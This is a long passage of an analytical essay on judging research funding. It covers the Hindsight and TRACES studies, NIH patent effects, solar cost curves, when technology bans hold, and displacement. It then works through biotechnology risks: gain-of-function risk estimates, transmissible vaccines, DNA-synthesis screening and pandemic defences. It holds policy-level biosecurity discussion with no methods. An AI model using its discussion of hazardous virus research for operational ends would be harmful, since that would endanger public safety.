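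The two studies disagree partly because they looked back over different periods. The Department of Defense counted only contributions made after 1945, or roughly the previous 20 years. In the TRACES histories, scientists had finished about 70% of the non-mission research at least 20 years before the innovation, but only 38% of the mission-oriented research. Of every 100 events in TRACES, 70 were non-mission research, 20 were mission-oriented research and 10 were development. A 20-year limit would keep about 21 of the non-mission events and 12 of the mission-oriented ones. If it kept all the development events, the non-mission share would fall from 70% to about 48%. A ten-year limit would reduce it to about 37%.

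That is still far above 0.3%, so the time limit can't fully explain the gap. The Department of Defense also counted only what a new weapon had and its predecessor lacked, which left out any science both relied on. TRACES mostly covered new kinds of product with no close predecessor. The studies also classified research differently. The Department of Defense called research undirected only if it wasn't clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission, while TRACES let each team classify events itself. Each agency found that the kind of research it usually funded was the important kind, which is a reason to be wary of both findings.

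A funder can't use either percentage to estimate what a grant is likely to produce, because both studies started from successful technologies. Suppose 70 of the key events behind some technologies came from 10,000 undirected projects, and 20 came from 1,000 directed ones. The directed projects would then have produced 2 key events per 100 projects, compared with only 0.7 for the undirected ones. The studies also didn't establish whether somebody else would have had the same idea a year later.

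The Hindsight report is more useful on how long research takes. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to get from idea to weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. The true delays for undirected research are probably longer, because the study went back only about 20 years and would have missed most of the longer ones. This gives a funder who wants a defence ready within fifteen years some reason to prefer directed research.

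The report also shows that people can badly misjudge what research a technology needs. Development of the Lance missile began after officials were assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, but about 41% of the new ideas used in the missile came later. The Department of Defense attributed such mistakes to engineers extrapolating too optimistically from experience. Funders of early research usually know much less than those engineers, who knew what they were trying to build.

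Some important scientific contributions came from people who weren't recognised experts. In the cases the investigators examined, other scientists had doubted the approach, and the person pursuing it moved away and found money elsewhere. The report concluded that every field should have several sources of funding. Having several sources is good for beneficial technologies, but it also makes harmful ones harder to stop.

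### What $10 million of medical research produces

Economists can estimate the effect of research funding by comparing fields that received more money with fields that received less. But funders favour promising fields, where companies might have produced more inventions anyway.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by using the fact that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants partly by luck. Committees of scientists rank the applications in their own specialty. Each institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then funds applications from many committees in order of rank until its money runs out. An application just above the cut-off is probably not much better than one just below it.

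Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off. If luck alone decided which of these won grants, about half of those in any field should win. Suppose eight of them are about cell signalling in cancer. Four would be expected to win, so if six do, the field has a windfall of two grants, worth about $3.2 million at the average size. A field's windfall in one year didn't predict its funding in the year before or after, which is what one would expect if the windfalls were luck. Azoulay and colleagues then checked whether fields with windfalls later produced more patents.

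An extra $10 million in NIH funding leads to an estimated 2.7 more company patents, or one for every two or three grants. The 95% interval runs from about zero to 5.3, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Estimates that use detailed statistical controls instead of funding windfalls are somewhat higher and much more precise, but more open to bias. Together, the two kinds of estimate make it likely that the money produces patents. The 2.7 includes all company patents on related subjects, whether or not they cite NIH research, so it would be close to zero if companies had simply cut back their own research wherever the government spent more.

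Few patents lead to a treatment. The same $10 million yields about 0.054 patents on approved drugs, and an approved drug has about eight patents on average, so it takes roughly $1.5 billion to produce one drug. Azoulay and colleagues value the extra patents from $10 million at between $14 million and $30 million. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, describes this value as the benefit to firms and consumers, but according to the study it covers only private value. The estimate also doesn't subtract any harm that the inventions do to other people.

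Much of the effect appeared outside the disease area that the money was meant for. An extra $10 million led to about 1.4 more patents in the funded area and 2.2 in others. (Azoulay and colleagues estimated these figures separately, so they don't add up to the overall estimate of 2.7.) The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect was larger in other areas than in the funded one. In one of their illustrations, the National Cancer Institute pays for a study of cell division in frog embryos, and the results help people who study ageing.

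In the programme formula, much of a grant's value may therefore come from technologies the funder wasn't thinking about. Suppose each patent does 1 unit of good, but some patents outside the funded area instead do 10 units of harm. With 1.4 patents inside the area and 2.2 outside it, the grant does more harm than good only if more than about 15% of the outside patents are harmful. That seems very unlikely for ordinary medicine, but we can be less sure about research on dangerous viruses, or AI safety research that also makes AI more capable.

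Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the NIH may be unable to anticipate which fields have the greatest potential to produce patents. If it had directed extra money to fields that were about to become productive, controlling for how promising each field was should have reduced the estimated effect of funding. Detailed controls lowered the estimate for patents that cite NIH research only from 2.6 to 2.5. Reviewers' rankings of grants close to the cut-off didn't predict later patents either. But Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that better scores were associated with better results across all funded grants, so reviewers can identify some of the strongest applications even if they can't rank those near the cut-off.

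Azoulay, Li and Sampat found no significant difference in how often basic and applied NIH grants helped to generate patents, according to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017). About 10% of NIH grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% led to a paper that a patent later cited. A funder choosing between two medical projects may therefore learn little from whether one of them is "basic", the distinction that Hindsight and TRACES disagreed about.

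In 2025 the same three economists and Matt Clancy asked what would have happened if the NIH had been 40% smaller. They identified the grants that such a budget would probably have excluded, and found that more than half of the drugs approved since 2000 had patents citing research from those grants. Companies clearly draw widely on public research, but the citations don't establish how many of those drugs would be missing without the grants. A cited paper may have been useful without being necessary, and another funder might have paid for the work. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily imply a larger effect than one drug per $1.5 billion.

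### Getting people to change subject

Funders who want a particular technology often have to persuade scientists to work on something new. Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) studies how much money this takes. The NIH lets most applicants choose their own topics, but it sometimes advertises grants on a topic it has chosen. Myers compared the advertised topics with scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied. He found that it takes a lot of money to move a scientist even slightly away from their previous subject. But the scientists who applied for these grants seem to have been more productive, which may outweigh the extra cost.

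A funder who wants new defences against a virus should therefore probably look first for people who already work on something similar. If the subject is new, there may be no such people, and paying for students to train in it may be better value than offering established scientists larger grants. But training takes years, so it helps only if the funder starts well before the defence is needed.

Governments can also change what companies work on by changing prices. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared the patents of carmakers that were affected differently by fuel taxes because they operated in different countries. When a company faced fuel prices 10% higher, it produced about 10% more patents on clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. Companies also tended to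 keep patenting the same kinds of technology as before. This makes early action more valuable, because a company that moves into clean technology now is more likely to stay there.

A big advantage of a fuel tax over a grant is that the government doesn't have to guess whether batteries or hydrogen will work better. But it does need something to tax. Fuel is easy to measure and does harm whenever someone burns it, while a method for making a virus spread more easily may do no harm until it causes a pandemic.

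In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (2025), Eugenie Dugoua and Todd Gerarden studied which inventors respond to prices. When natural gas became more expensive, most of the extra patents on clean electricity came from people who already worked on it, and newcomers responded less. This fits Myers's finding that people are slow to change subject, and it suggests that the number of trained people limits how much higher prices can increase innovation.

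If few people can do a kind of research, a larger budget for it may mostly raise their pay. Austan Goolsbee showed in 1998 that US government spending on research significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers, especially in defence-related fields. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30% to 50% too high. Higher wages also make research more expensive for companies that receive no public money, so they may do less of it.

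### Solar power

The most famous attempts to speed up a technology are the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. Sandberg thinks each probably brought its goal forward by at least a decade, but he considers them poor models because both grew out of arms races and used a noticeable part of a superpower's budget. He prefers solar power as a model, which governments supported for decades as a substitute for fossil fuels.

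The price of solar modules fell by more than 99% between 1976 and 2019. It has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped has doubled. If that continues, a tenfold increase in the total would roughly halve the price, because ten is about 3.3 doublings and 0.8 to the power of 3.3 is about 0.48. Cheaper modules sell better, which leads to the next doubling.

Several governments contributed to this. The United States paid for research and bought early modules in the 1970s, Japan subsidised panels on roofs from 1994, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed owners a high price for solar electricity for twenty years. Chinese companies then built much larger factories, partly to supply the German market. Blanco, de Coninck and colleagues (2022), in *Innovation, technology development and transfer*, a chapter of a report by the UN's climate panel, conclude with high confidence that research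 funding combined with measures to increase demand reduces costs faster than either does alone. They are less sure about individual policies such as guaranteed prices and taxes, whose effects on innovation range from negligible to positive.

Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, attributed about 60% of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that expanded the market. This share includes the effects of private research and larger factories that the growing market made worthwhile, so it depends on how much of that market would have existed without the policies. Satellites, remote telephone relays and pocket calculators all used solar cells before rooftop panels were common.

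The 20% figure can't show how much the subsidies mattered, because two explanations fit it. Suppose total shipments double every two and a half years and the price falls by 20% with each doubling. The price then falls by about 8.5% a year. If shipments cause the fall, a subsidy that doubles total shipments brings every later price forward by two and a half years. But prices might fall over time anyway, perhaps because chipmakers keep improving the handling of silicon, and the falling prices might cause the shipments. In that case, the same subsidy doesn't make prices fall any sooner.

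François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer (2022) found a way to separate these explanations in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* They studied American production in the Second World War, when the government ordered weapons because it needed them and not because they had become cheap. About half of the fall in costs came from producing more, and the other half would have happened over time anyway. If solar power were similar, the subsidy in the example would bring lower prices about 15 months sooner. Solar modules are very different from bombers, so this is only a rough guide, but it is better than assuming that subsidies caused all of the fall in prices or none of it.

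Solar power may also have been an unusually easy technology to speed up. Sandberg argues that research is most likely to solve a problem when it improves a standard technical core that already exists, and solar power has had one, the basic silicon cell, since 1954. A funder is in a much better position with a working device that is too expensive than with only an idea. Sandberg also expects money to achieve more in neglected and unglamorous fields, because early work in a new area teaches a great deal and later work has to be more extensive to find anything new.

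### When bans hold

Governments also try to slow technologies down. Sandberg reviewed a long list of attempts and found that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment or has an obvious use, when few people want it, or when one body can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to get it are strong, or when many regulators, developers or customers are involved. The table gives examples of these conditions, mostly from his list.

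| What matters | Bans or controls that mostly held | Bans or controls that mostly failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How visible the work is | Nuclear weapons; chemical weapons | Strong encryption in the 1990s; file sharing |
| How much people want it | Human reproductive cloning; changing the weather as a weapon | Recreational drugs; margarine in Canada |
| How many people have to cooperate | Card payments to gambling websites in the United States; secret patents | Embryonic stem-cell research; genetically modified crops worldwide |

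A ban can work without all three advantages. Cloning a person would need only a fairly ordinary laboratory, but few people want to do it. Some governments desperately want nuclear weapons, but enriching uranium takes large plants that are hard to hide. Sandberg thinks that political pressure has done even more than legal restrictions to stop the spread of these weapons. Bans on recreational drugs have none of the advantages, and decades of effort by most governments have not stopped people making the drugs.

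The conditions are less useful for prediction than the table suggests, because Sandberg worked them out from the same cases. It can also be hard to know in advance whether a condition will hold. Demand for weather weapons was low when governments banned them in 1977, partly because cloud seeding in the Vietnam War had been unreliable. A reliable method might increase demand and make the ban much harder to enforce.

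None of the bans on Sandberg's list was completely effective, but classing them as successes or failures leaves out how long they delayed a technology. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for the ban. Sandberg counts this among the less successful attempts, and people did smuggle margarine, but a ban that held back a dangerous technology for close to sixty years would be a great success.

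Bans affect researchers more than criminals, because researchers usually work in the open for institutions that obey the law. Drug bans drastically reduced scientific research on drugs such as psychedelics, while illegal laboratories went on inventing new drugs and cheaper ways to make fentanyl. A ban can therefore stop the people who might have found medical uses or ways to reduce harm, while people with no interest in either continue. Before supporting a ban, a funder should check who is likely to obey it.

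### When others fill the gap

A programme achieves less than it seems to if other people would have done the same work, or if they step in when it ends. This is *displacement*. It applies to bans as well as to grants:

actual speed-up = apparent speed-up × (1 − share that others replace)

If a funder withdraws support that seemed to bring a hazard forward by 12 months, but others replace 70% of it, the withdrawal delays the hazard by only about 3.6 months.

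In 1996 the US Congress banned federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. In 2001 President Bush allowed federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research, but only on existing cell lines. According to Sandberg, private funders continued to support the research, and several states also paid for it, partly to stop scientists moving abroad. California alone approved $3 billion in 2004.

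Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) by comparing American research on these cells with the output expected from earlier trends and similar fields. After the 2001 decision, output was 35% to 40% below that level. Most of the shortfall came in the first two years or so, and output then recovered, thanks mainly to scientists at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners.

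If output was 40% below normal for two years and normal after that, American researchers lost about ten months of work to the restriction. Someone who had measured the early shortfall and assumed it would last ten years would have predicted a loss of four years. The whole field was probably delayed by less than ten months, because laboratories in other countries kept working.

Displacement can make a restriction harmful. Suppose a ban on one kind of hazardous research stops half of the work, and the other half moves to countries where laboratories are three times as likely to have an accident. The total risk of an accident rises by half. Whether this happens depends on how easily the work can move, which a government can partly judge from where the relevant scientists and equipment already are.

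Displacement can change whether the virus grant is worth making, in either direction. The grant appeared to bring the vaccine method forward by 12 months and the hazardous one by 3, so it broke even if a month of the hazard did 4 times as much harm as a month of the vaccine did good. But vaccines are popular with funders. If others would have provided three quarters of the vaccine's speed-up and none of the hazard's, the grant really brings each method forward by 3 months, and it is harmful if a month of the hazard does even slightly more harm than a month of the vaccine does good. If another laboratory was about to publish the hazardous method anyway, the grant adds nothing to the hazard and is clearly worth making.

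The funders who step back can also spend their money elsewhere. A health ministry that no longer needs to pay for the vaccine might fund another vaccine or something useless, and the grant deserves some of the credit or blame for that.

Displacement is a good reason to look for projects that nobody else will support, since the funder's money makes the most difference there. But refusals by other funders can also be a warning, as in the example of the unilateralist's curse. A funder can often tell the two situations apart by asking the others why they said no. Their refusals are encouraging if the project was outside their area, but not if they thought someone could misuse it.

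## What a sector analysis requires, worked through for biotechnology

The hypothetical virus grant affected only two technologies, a vaccine method and a hazardous laboratory method. A real programme in biotechnology can affect dozens, and its funder has to work out how they interact before deciding whether the programme does more good than harm.

No single source sets out a full procedure for a sector analysis, so the list below combines steps from several sources, most of which address narrower questions.

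1. List the technologies in enough detail for each to have a fairly clear effect. In *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working group of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, found that experiments with the same label can carry very different risks.
2. Work out which technologies depend on which. Sandberg points out that one technology can require another, change what it does or take its place.
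3. Identify who would use each technology, and for what. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes how the consultancy Gryphon Scientific did this for virus laboratories by studying past attacks and the security that attackers would face.
4. Estimate how each technology changes the risk from the others, which is the central idea of Sandbrink and colleagues.
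5. Estimate how much sooner each would arrive with the programme than without it. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argue that funders should compare a set of projects that includes a risky one with a set that spends the same money on something else.
6. Change the assumptions and see which changes reverse the verdict, as Beckstead did for the speed of AI development.
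7. Name the observations that would change the verdict, and arrange to collect them. The NSABB's working group suggested that the government gather data on laboratory accidents and adapt its rules to what it learns.

### Choosing what to list

Biotechnology as a whole has probably done far more good than harm, but knowing this doesn't help a funder much, because no grant speeds up all of biotechnology equally. The field includes bacteria that make insulin for people with diabetes. It also includes an Australian experiment on mousepox, published in 2001, by researchers looking for a way to control plagues of mice by making them infertile. The virus didn't normally kill the mice they used, but according to Beckstead and Ord, the researchers accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even in mice that were immune to the original.

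"Gain-of-function research" is also too broad a category. It covers any research that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and most of it is harmless. Vaccine makers, for example, need flu viruses altered to grow well in the laboratory. The NSABB group singled out a much smaller class, research that could produce a microbe that both spreads uncontrollably among people and makes many of them seriously ill.

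Gryphon divided the subject more finely, into seven traits and four groups of viruses. It found that making bird flu spread more easily between people could greatly increase the risk of a pandemic, while none of the other changes increased it. A funder who listed only "bird flu research" would have missed this difference.

A sensible rule is to divide an entry whenever a funder could support one part without the other and the two parts would have different effects. Dividing further is a waste of time if it wouldn't change any decision.

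### What depends on what, and who would use it

A vaccine researcher can order a viral gene from a company that makes DNA instead of waiting for a sample from abroad, but someone who wants to recreate a dangerous virus might try to order its parts the same way. Cheaper DNA therefore brings both vaccines and hazards sooner. Research into what makes a virus dangerous can also help companies decide which orders to refuse and help an attacker decide what to order.

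The NSABB group concluded from Gryphon's work that the likeliest threats involve insiders with direct access to dangerous microbes, or outsiders who work through them. Outsiders acting alone have little chance if the required security systems work. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Research meant for defence can therefore also give a potential attacker access to dangerous microbes.

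Casagrande estimated that if somebody covertly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would equal that from accidental infections. Such rare attacks could matter this much because a member of the public who doesn't know about the infection goes on meeting people, whereas laboratory workers have health checks and their employers can isolate them.

The list of likely users can go out of date. Beckstead and Ord thought in 2014 that within a few decades a single undetected terrorist group might be able to engineer and release a pathogen. Hong and colleagues' trial is somewhat reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 AI models, but a funder would have to check again as the models improve.

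### Vaccines that spread by themselves

The list needs at least two entries for vaccines. An ordinary vaccine reaches only those who receive a dose. A *transmissible vaccine* is a weakened or harmless virus that spreads from animal to animal and protects each one. Researchers have proposed such vaccines for wild animals that carry diseases dangerous to people, because there are too many of these animals to inject individually.

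Spanish researchers tried a transmissible vaccine on a small island and reported the results in 2001. They released about 150 rabbits, roughly half of them vaccinated. A month later, more than half of the unvaccinated rabbits they caught had antibodies against the two target diseases.

Suppose each vaccinated animal passes the vaccine to *r* others on average. If *r* is below 1, each dose eventually protects about

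1/(1 − *r*)

animals. That is two animals if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. Once *r* is above 1, the vaccine can keep spreading without any further doses, and nobody can easily stop it.

Viruses evolve, so *r* may not stay where the vaccine's designers set it. A vaccine with an *r* of 0.5 would have to become twice as transmissible to spread out of control, but one with an *r* of 0.9 would need to become only about 11% more transmissible. A transmissible vaccine with an *r* low enough to be clearly safe therefore saves few doses.

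The oral polio vaccine shows that this kind of evolution is a danger. It contains weakened live viruses that sometimes spread from vaccinated children to others. Where few people are immune, these viruses have occasionally regained the ability to paralyse. In 2020 such strains paralysed more than 1,000 people, while wild polio paralysed 140. The vaccine has still prevented far more paralysis than it has caused, so the possibility of evolution isn't enough reason to reject a transmissible vaccine.

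Sandberg considers engineered vaccines that spread among wild animals a clear security risk, and suggests delivering the vaccine without a virus. If a virus is necessary, he prefers methods that stop it passing the modification on to its descendants. Vaccine baits are an older substitute. European governments have used them against rabies in foxes since the late 1970s, and have eliminated the disease in foxes from most of western Europe.

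Baits cost more because somebody has to keep distributing them as new foxes are born. A transmissible vaccine with an *r* of 0.5 would halve the number of doses, but that seems too small a benefit to justify creating a virus that might evolve and developing methods that others could misuse. The case for a transmissible vaccine is stronger for animals that won't eat bait or that nobody can reach, though a funder would first want to know whether researchers could develop another way to deliver an ordinary vaccine to them.

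### Defences against pandemics

The following table places several technologies in the four classes. It also estimates how much the research on each overlaps with hazardous work, because a programme that shares few methods with such work is unlikely to speed it up by accident.

| Technology | Class | Who has to adopt it | What it shares with hazardous work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Safety | Companies that sell DNA, or machines that make it | Knowledge of which sequences are dangerous |
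| Monitoring sewage for pathogens | Defensive | Health agencies | Very little |
| Respirators | Defensive | Employers and the people who wear them | Almost nothing |
| Germicidal far-ultraviolet light | Defensive | Owners of buildings | Almost nothing |
| Vaccine baits for wildlife | Substitute for transmissible vaccines | Governments | Some vaccine methods |

DNA-synthesis screening means checking orders, and often customers, before making the DNA. Sandberg thinks companies will need better methods than comparing orders with a list of known pathogens. He also expects that small machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory will need new safeguards. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that screening software missed many harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. After software makers updated their systems, the systems caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins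 most likely to work.

Screening depends on companies adopting it. If nine in ten companies screen their orders, an attacker can look for the tenth, so 90% coverage may prevent much less than 90% of misuse. Screening could be very valuable if governments made it compulsory. The experts in the 2025 forecasts of biological risk thought that compulsory screening and stronger safeguards on AI models would together remove most of the risk that AI had added.

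Pathogen surveillance also needs to be divided into separate entries. Health agencies can look for viruses in sewage and hospital samples, which gives earlier warning of an outbreak whether it began in nature or in a laboratory. Searching wild animals for unknown viruses and studying which could infect people carries additional risks, because the results could also help someone choose a weapon, and the people collecting samples might become infected. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development began a roughly $125 million programme of this kind, and closed it in 2023 after critics raised such concerns.

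Respirators, which filter the air a person breathes, protect against nearly any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified yet. But in a second presentation, in February 2016, Casagrande noted that people wear, assemble or maintain powered respirators badly far more often than manufacturers produce faulty ones. Funding a respirator that is hard to put on wrongly might therefore achieve more than funding a better filter.

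Germicidal far-ultraviolet lamps inactivate microbes in the air. Their light, usually at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, hardly penetrates the dead outer layer of the skin, so the lamps can run while people are in the room. Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported in 2022 that the lamps reduced an airborne bacterium by more than 98% in a room-sized chamber. The lamps also produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs and react with other chemicals indoors.

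Cleaner air in a test chamber doesn't guarantee fewer infections. A randomised trial of an older type of germicidal lamp in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure. The lamps may have been in the wrong rooms, or people may have caught infections in places without lamps. Before paying for millions of far-ultraviolet lamps, a funder would learn more from a trial that counts illnesses than from another measurement of microbes.

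Sandberg expects a protective technology to work best when it acts directly on the problem and spreads easily. Respirators and lamps act directly on airborne infection, and they would be useful against ordinary flu even if no engineered pandemic came. This makes them easier to judge than a method whose value depends on several other predictions being correct.

### The attempt at a full analysis

Gain-of-function research became controversial after two groups modified the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for research likely to make flu viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous or more transmissible. It then commissioned Gryphon's assessment, which took about eight months. The assessment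 cost $1.1 million and ran to 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

For accidents, Gryphon calculated

risk = chance of an infection outside containment × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × harm from a global outbreak.

To estimate the chance of an infection, analysts drew *fault trees*, diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the combinations of errors and breakdowns that could cause it. They estimated the other two quantities with models of how diseases spread. They ran the calculations many times with different inputs, and compared each modified virus with a natural one.

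Casagrande reported that only a small minority of accidents with even the most contagious flu viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. But a flu virus that spread as well as past pandemic strains and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater risk than any known natural strain.

Gryphon also found that some gain-of-function research was hard to replace. Vaccine makers relied on viruses modified to grow faster, and regulators needed to know how easily a virus could become resistant to a new drug. The case for making bird flu more transmissible was weaker. The results could help officials decide which natural strains to make vaccines against in advance, but other kinds of data contributed more to that decision.

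The NSABB group thought the assessment was thorough but saw a serious limitation. Gryphon could estimate how much a modification increased risk, but not how large the risk was to begin with. A tenfold increase in a one-in-a-billion risk adds 9 in a billion, while doubling a risk of one in 10,000 adds more than 10,000 times as much. The group also doubted that the analysis could reliably detect a doubling.

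The missing data were mostly rates of human error. Casagrande said that nearly all dangerous laboratory accidents involve a mistake, yet his team found very little data on mistakes in biology laboratories, apart from animal bites, so it had to borrow error rates from other industries. Comparing a modified virus with a natural one removed much of this uncertainty, because the same person would make the same mistakes with either.

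The results depended on which natural virus Gryphon used for comparison. It first compared modified pandemic flu viruses with the strain that caused the 1918 pandemic, because the government allowed research on that strain and so seemed to accept its risk. That strain was so dangerous that most modifications looked unimportant by comparison. In January 2016, Casagrande reported that drug resistance was the only trait that significantly raised the risk from past pandemic strains. Gryphon then took into account that many people now have some immunity to the 1918 strain, and by February it found that greater transmissibility and the ability to evade existing immunity also raised the risk significantly.

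Casagrande concluded that comparisons of this kind could not settle whether an experiment was worth its risk until the government decided how much risk it would accept. He asked whether it made sense to stop funding research on modified viruses while paying for research on natural ones that could cause a worse pandemic. That inconsistency might be as much a reason to restrict research on the natural viruses as to fund research on the modified ones.

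In the assessment, Gryphon also described the benefits without estimating how likely they were or how many lives they would save, so nobody could compare them with the risks in the same units. The NSABB group accepted that this may have been the best anyone could do with the information available.

### How often a laboratory would start a pandemic

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, had already tried to estimate the absolute risk of creating transmissible bird flu viruses. They started from American records of work with dangerous microbes, which listed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. That is about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory each year. Published models suggested a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two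 probabilities gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year.

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected, the upper figure being close to the recorded death rate for H5N1. They arrived at an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each laboratory-year. (They give the toll of the mildest pandemic as 2 million, but their inputs imply about 17 million, which also fits the 2,000.)

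Ron Fouchier led one of the two groups behind the ferret experiments. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published in January 2015, he calculated that his own laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else far less often than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table shows where that factor comes from.

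| What Fouchier changed | Reduction in risk |
| --- | --- |
| Counted only infections with viruses, of which the records had none | 4 times |
| Assumed 10 people with access, where the average laboratory had 34 | 3.4 times |
| Allowed for airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times |
| Vaccinated the staff | 2.9 times |
| Gave antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times |
| Assumed that treated, vaccinated people release less virus | 100 times |
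| Quarantined exposed staff | 100 times |
| Assumed that the virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 times |

Some of these changes are reasonable. Lipsitch and Inglesby had said that better containment and vaccination might make their estimates too high. Fouchier openly states that he assumed the factor of ten for cabinets and training because nobody had measured it.

The absence of recorded infections is weak evidence that the risk is low, like the absence of a rare side effect in a drug trial. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years, or about 0.15% a year, only slightly below their original figure of 0.2%. They added that infections often go unreported, and that workers in several other countries had caught viruses in high-containment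 laboratories.

Fouchier also multiplied the risk reductions from the safeguards together as though they were independent. The drugs and the quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, and the reduced release of virus depends partly on the drugs. Together, these three safeguards are supposed to reduce the risk by a factor of 50,000. If staff failed to notice one exposure in ten, and all three safeguards failed in those cases, the risk would fall only by a factor of about ten, and the estimate would drop from 33 billion years to about 7 million.

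Accidents can also bypass the safeguards. In 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory, whose staff didn't know it contained H5N1. Nobody became infected, but workers can't take the right precautions for a virus they don't know they are handling.

When a calculation gives a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong usually matters more than the answer, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier overlooked an important route of escape, and that if he did, the risk is at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, about 3,000 times Fouchier's highest estimate. Fouchier's laboratory may well have been very safe, but no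 amount of experience with laboratories could justify a figure like one in 33 billion years.

Fouchier's estimate also applied to only one, unusually careful laboratory. Klotz (2015) considered a combined 0.03% chance of escape for all 30 laboratories that might do such work, and doubted that all of them would match Fouchier's precautions. If an escape has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic, and the pandemic would kill 140 million people, that probability means 4,200 expected deaths. Fouchier objected in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015) that Klotz had not justified how the numbers should change to reflect the precautions in his laboratory. The objection is fair, but a funder deciding about the whole field still needs a figure for less careful laboratories.

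Fouchier and his critics also disagreed about how dangerous the virus would be in people. Fouchier argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among humans, and that the 60% death rate left out unrecorded mild cases. In *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (2015), Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues compiled 240 estimates of flu transmission and found that transmission in ferrets explained 66% of the variation in human transmission across flu subtypes. Ferret results are therefore informative, but they can't establish how well one newly modified strain would spread among people.

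Fouchier's last argument was that natural flu pandemics happen about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. That is true on his figures. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 30 ordinary laboratories would together have a 0.3% to 3% chance of starting a pandemic each year, compared with about 3% for nature. In any case, the natural risk doesn't justify adding a laboratory risk unless the research reduces the natural one.

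### Which assumptions reverse the verdict

We can find out which of these disagreements matter by using the estimates to evaluate the virus grant. Suppose the grant pays for ten laboratory-years of work on transmissible flu viruses, and also makes it possible, three months sooner, to produce a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a vaccine that fast would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths from covid-19. If a similar pandemic comes every 30 years, the three-month speed-up saves about 70,000 lives on average. If other funders would have provided three quarters of that speed-up anyway, the grant saves about 17,000.

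| Estimate of accident risk | Expected deaths from ten laboratory-years | If the grant saves 70,000 lives | If it saves 17,000 lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fouchier's highest, with a worst-case pandemic | Fewer than 1 | Good | Good |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest | 20,000 | Good | Bad |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest | 14 million | Bad | Bad |

The accident rate has by far the largest effect. What other funders would have done matters only near the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. A funder with a limited budget for analysis should therefore spend most of it on studying accidents rather than on the vaccine's arrival date.

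However, the table treats the vaccine work and the hazardous experiments as a single package. Lipsitch and Inglesby's main point about benefits is that a funder can often pay for the vaccine without the hazardous experiments and spend the money saved on something safer. If the vaccine doesn't need those experiments, dropping them is better in every row. So the funder only has to ask what the hazardous work adds to the vaccine.

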